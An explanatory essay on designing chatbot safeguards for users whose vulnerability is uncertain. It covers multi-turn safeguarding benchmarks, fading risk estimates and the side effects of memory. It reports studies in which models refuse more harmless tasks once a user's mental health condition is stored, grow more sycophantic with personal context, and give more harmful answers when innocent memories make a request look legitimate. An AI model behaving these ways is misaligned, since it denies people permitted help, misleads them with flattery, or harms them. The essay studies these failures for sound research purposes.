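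Even a correct age may not predict risk. The 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia will turn 18 within a year. ChatGPT will then remove the teen protections by default and stop sending safety alerts to a linked parent, although the danger of a relapse will be no lower than it was the day before. The user can turn the filter for sensitive content back on, but OpenAI warns that this does not restore all the protections.

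## Protecting users when their traits are uncertain

Most attributes are harder to check than age, so a developer who wants to protect vulnerable users needs a design that still works when guesses about them are poor. The table compares five designs, which a service can combine.

| Design | What it takes in | Assumptions it avoids | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to signs in the current conversation | The messages so far | That the attribute lasts and, mostly, that it predicts risk in a later conversation | Misses anything the user said last week |
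| Ask the user | An answer to a direct question | That users reveal the attribute unprompted and, mostly, that the system scores it correctly | Interrupts people, who may lie |
| Verify a fact | A document or official record | The same two, and that the attribute lasts if its end date is known | Collects sensitive documents and works for few attributes |
| Keep a probability that fades | Signs from past and present conversations | None entirely, but it replaces "the attribute lasts" with an estimate of how long | Stores sensitive guesses about people |
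| Give everyone the protective default | Nothing about the user | All four | Makes answers less useful to most people |

### Signs in the current conversation

Laws in California and New York require companion chatbots to have ways of responding when users express suicidal thoughts, but many people express them less directly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests how models respond when signs of trouble are scattered through an ordinary conversation.

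The researchers worked with three mental health support workers to write 21 messages from a user who wants help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend. They then added five remarks that together suggested one problem: depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the remarks included sleeping badly and having little appetite. One version put all five remarks in the last message, and another put one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how firmly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. A reply met the standard if it was at least as firm as both workers expected.

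| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

By the last message, every model had received the same five remarks in both versions, so a longer memory would not have closed the gap. The result for Claude Opus 5 shows that a model can do well on this test without a stored profile. But the figures cover only conversations that contained warning signs, and a model that set every task aside to discuss the user's safety would have scored 100%. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety filters that companies add to their products.

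A filter that checks each message separately is even more likely to miss scattered signs. Suppose 2% of users are in serious trouble, and each of five remarks is twice as common among them as among other users. One remark raises the probability from 2% to only 3.9%, but all five raise it to about 40% if they are independent. The real figure would be lower because such remarks tend to occur together. People who sleep badly, for example, often eat badly too, whatever the cause. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes scoring the conversation as a whole to avoid missing scattered signs. Its test set pairs risky conversations with harmless ones of the same length, so that a system can't succeed by flagging long conversations.

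A safeguard can also check the chatbot's messages without inferring anything about the user. In the simulations described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, worrying chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on. It increased earliest and most sharply when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their experiences glorified.

### Asking, verifying and protecting everyone

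People often leave out what matters, even with a doctor. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors, in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. They also cite an experiment in which people were less afraid of revealing things about themselves when they believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated. A chatbot may therefore learn more by asking questions, as the RAISE agent does, than by waiting for users to volunteer information.

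There is limited evidence that more facts about a user lead to safer answers. Adding five facts to a question closed only part of the gap that Kempermann and colleagues found for highly vulnerable clients. Asking for more facts can also bother users. Few people who want a pasta recipe would welcome a question about suicide, so a service should ask only when the answer would change its reply.

Verification gives much better evidence, but only about facts. A passport can show someone's age, as in ChatGPT's checks through Persona, and a professional register could show that someone is a pharmacist, but neither shows that the person is safe tonight. A service that relaxes its safeguards for verified pharmacists still relies on the fourth assumption, that a verified fact predicts the risk of the next conversation.

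A protective default avoids the need to infer users' traits, but it can do harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) points to emerging evidence that abrupt refusals and overly restrictive safety behaviour can cause distress. A default can instead be a conditional warning. For example, an answer about painkillers can advise anyone who takes anticoagulants to check with a pharmacist first. Readers then decide whether the warning applies to them, and the chatbot doesn't need their medical history. This works less well for someone who doesn't recognise their own condition, such as a person in the early stages of mania.

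### The case for keeping a history

If the five remarks in Peart and colleagues' test had been spread across five conversations, a chatbot without memory would have seen only one at a time. Human services have also failed to connect separate pieces of evidence. A British government analysis of domestic homicides, described by Peart and colleagues, found six cases in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, the police had assessed only the current incident.

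They also cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although many had a known history of self-harm or substance misuse. This is weaker evidence for keeping a history, since staff often already knew the patient's history. Giving that history more weight would also have produced many more false alarms.

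OpenAI makes a similar case for its safety summaries, the temporary notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to another. Mental health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary and how long the model should use it, but OpenAI doesn't specify the duration in its announcement.

OpenAI collected more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most summaries contained a small imprecision, or that five in six were perfect and the rest got the lowest score, which would be much worse for the people those summaries described. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't show how a wrong summary affects the person it describes.

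The same update increased safe responses within long single conversations, by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50%, if it is a relative gain, could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

### A probability that fades

A system that keeps history could store a probability instead of a label such as "suicidal". Suppose 2% of a service's users are having suicidal thoughts at any given time. A new user has no history, so the system starts at 2%. Today's conversation contains a sign that appears in 60% of conversations with users who have such thoughts and 3% of conversations with other users. The sign's likelihood ratio is 60 / 3, or 20.

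prior odds = 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204

new odds = 0.0204 × 20 = 0.408

new probability = 0.408 / 1.408 = 29%.

If the user doesn't return, the estimate should move back towards the base rate, because some people who had such thoughts will have recovered. Let *p* be today's estimate, *b* the base rate and *h* the proportion of the difference between them that remains after a week. After *t* weeks,

estimate = *b* + (*p* − *b*) × *h*^*t*.

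If half of the difference disappears every two weeks, *h* is about 0.71.

| Weeks since the conversation | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 12 | 2% |

If the system withholds some answers only when the probability is at least 5%, as in one of the earlier examples, it would answer normally again after about six weeks.

If the user comes back in week 4 and the same kind of sign appears again, the estimate rises from 9% to 66%. It would be 29% again if the system had no memory, and 89% if the system had never let the first estimate fade. If the new conversation contains no such sign, the estimate falls only to about 4%, because 40% of conversations with users who have suicidal thoughts also lack the sign.

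These calculations treat the two signs as separate evidence. For someone like the nurse who asks about overdoses for work, the second sign adds almost nothing, so the system should use a lower likelihood ratio for a sign that repeats an earlier one. It should also treat a correction such as "that was for my novel" as new evidence that lowers the estimate, but perhaps not by much, since people in danger may give false explanations.

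The table makes the rate of fading look easier to choose than it is. *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, the plan for a study that questions people several times a day, describes suicidal crises as typically brief. But *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them after two years. In the example, that would put the user's probability after two years at about 11%. Most of this comes from multiplying the 29% chance that the first sign was correct by a third. A system that let the estimate fall to 2% would understate the chance that the user is still vulnerable.

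A developer could keep two estimates for each user, one of immediate crisis that fades within hours or days, and one of longer-lasting vulnerability that fades over months. This resembles the STARTS model, which separates brief, slowly changing and permanent parts. The evidence for such a design is still indirect. Studies of symptoms support letting estimates fade in general, but they don't provide the rates for chatbot users, and OpenAI's temporary summaries are written notes rather than probabilities.

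### Harm from stored information

Even accurate, harmless memories can weaken a model's safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, which compares how models answer the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user. The memories came from long, ordinary conversations that ten fictional people had about their work, hobbies and plans. Guo and colleagues tested five models, each with five memory systems, and used an automatic judge to count harmful answers.

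Memory increased the rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7% relative to the same model without memory. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. The models tested are no longer current.

Guo and colleagues call the problem "intent legitimation", where something innocent in the user's past makes a harmful request look reasonable. To test this explanation, they added harmless conversations about one theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. With GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. So a note that a user is short of money, stored to protect them from bad financial advice, might make a model more willing to help them with a harmful financial scheme.

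A short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests reduced harmful answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini. The rate of harmful answers fell below that of the model without memory in two of the systems but stayed slightly above it in the third, which also became noticeably worse at using its memories to answer ordinary questions.

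Stored information can also make a chatbot too agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

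The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with an instruction to personalise the answer and a short memory profile drawn from that history. The changes in the table are regression estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
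| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The instruction to personalise may be partly responsible, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of the stored facts. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.1 shows that the effect isn't inevitable. The automatic judge matched human raters 81.5% of the time, so the exact figures may be off, but probably not by enough to explain a change of 45 points.

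*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports higher failure rates for 18 models when they were given stored memories. The median model let irrelevant memories affect its answer in 53% of one set of tests and deferred to the user's stored beliefs or identity in 97% of another. But the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in normal use.

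A stored record that a user is vulnerable can also lead a system to refuse too much. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of 176 harmless tasks when it had no information about the user, 38.1% when it had a short description of their job and hobbies, and 46.0% when that description also included "I have a mental health condition." More than half of the increase came from the ordinary description. Across the models tested, the extra effect of mentioning mental health was modest and not always statistically significant. Still, a system that attached this sentence to every request could deny someone ordinary help because they once disclosed their condition.

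### Which inferences users accept

In May 2026, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues reported in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to inferences drawn from their own chat histories. They built a tool that generated the inferences and showed the messages behind each one. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of the inferences themselves, and the tool chose the other half for being sensitive.

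Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Accurate inferences could also cause discomfort, as 15 of the uncomfortable inferences were right and 22 were wrong. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.7.

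Who used an inference affected participants' comfort with access to it more than any other factor measured. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used the inference to improve future conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants were also less willing to share inferences about relationships than about interests.

Many of the participants' objections match the measurement problems in real chat histories. One person's profile recorded a job description they had pasted in as a fact about them, and another's listed a single request as a habit. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of accurate ones and let temporary ones expire. A probability that fades over time would make temporary inferences expire automatically, but users would still need to see the evidence behind an inference to correct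 it.

Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly young, familiar with AI and willing to let a research tool analyse their chats. The survey asked about better conversations, advertising and outside tools, but not about a system that refuses an answer or alerts a relative. Someone who is happy for ChatGPT to remember their interests might feel very differently about a stored estimate of their suicide risk. A service could let users see and challenge such an estimate without letting them delete it instantly, but the survey results don't show whether users would accept that compromise.

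### What a developer should publish

Before a service acts on an inferred trait, its developer should publish four kinds of evidence:

1. *Retest agreement.* The developer should score the same users in separate conversations, on different topics, a day, a month and six months apart. Where possible, the developer should also repeat an independent measure, such as a questionnaire, at the same times.
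2. *Accuracy by group.* Sensitivity and false positive rates should be given separately by age, gender, language and occupation, along with the number of people in each group and how the developer established the truth.
3. *Calibration.* The developer should compare the system's probabilities with how many users really have the attribute, at the real base rate, and again weeks later if the system lets its estimates fade.
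4. *Outcomes of flagged and unflagged users.* The developer should report what the service did, whom it helped, whom it harmed and whom it missed.

The fourth is the hardest to collect. In the earlier example of a million users, the system did not flag nearly 950,000 of them, including 150 who were planning suicide. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two of these people on average. The developer could instead check more of the users who scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to represent everyone.

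Comparing flagged with unflagged users also doesn't show whether the response works, because flagged users should already be at higher risk. If clinicians don't know which of two responses is better, the service could randomly assign users who agree to take part to one or the other and compare the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement of its safety summaries includes none of these four kinds of evidence.
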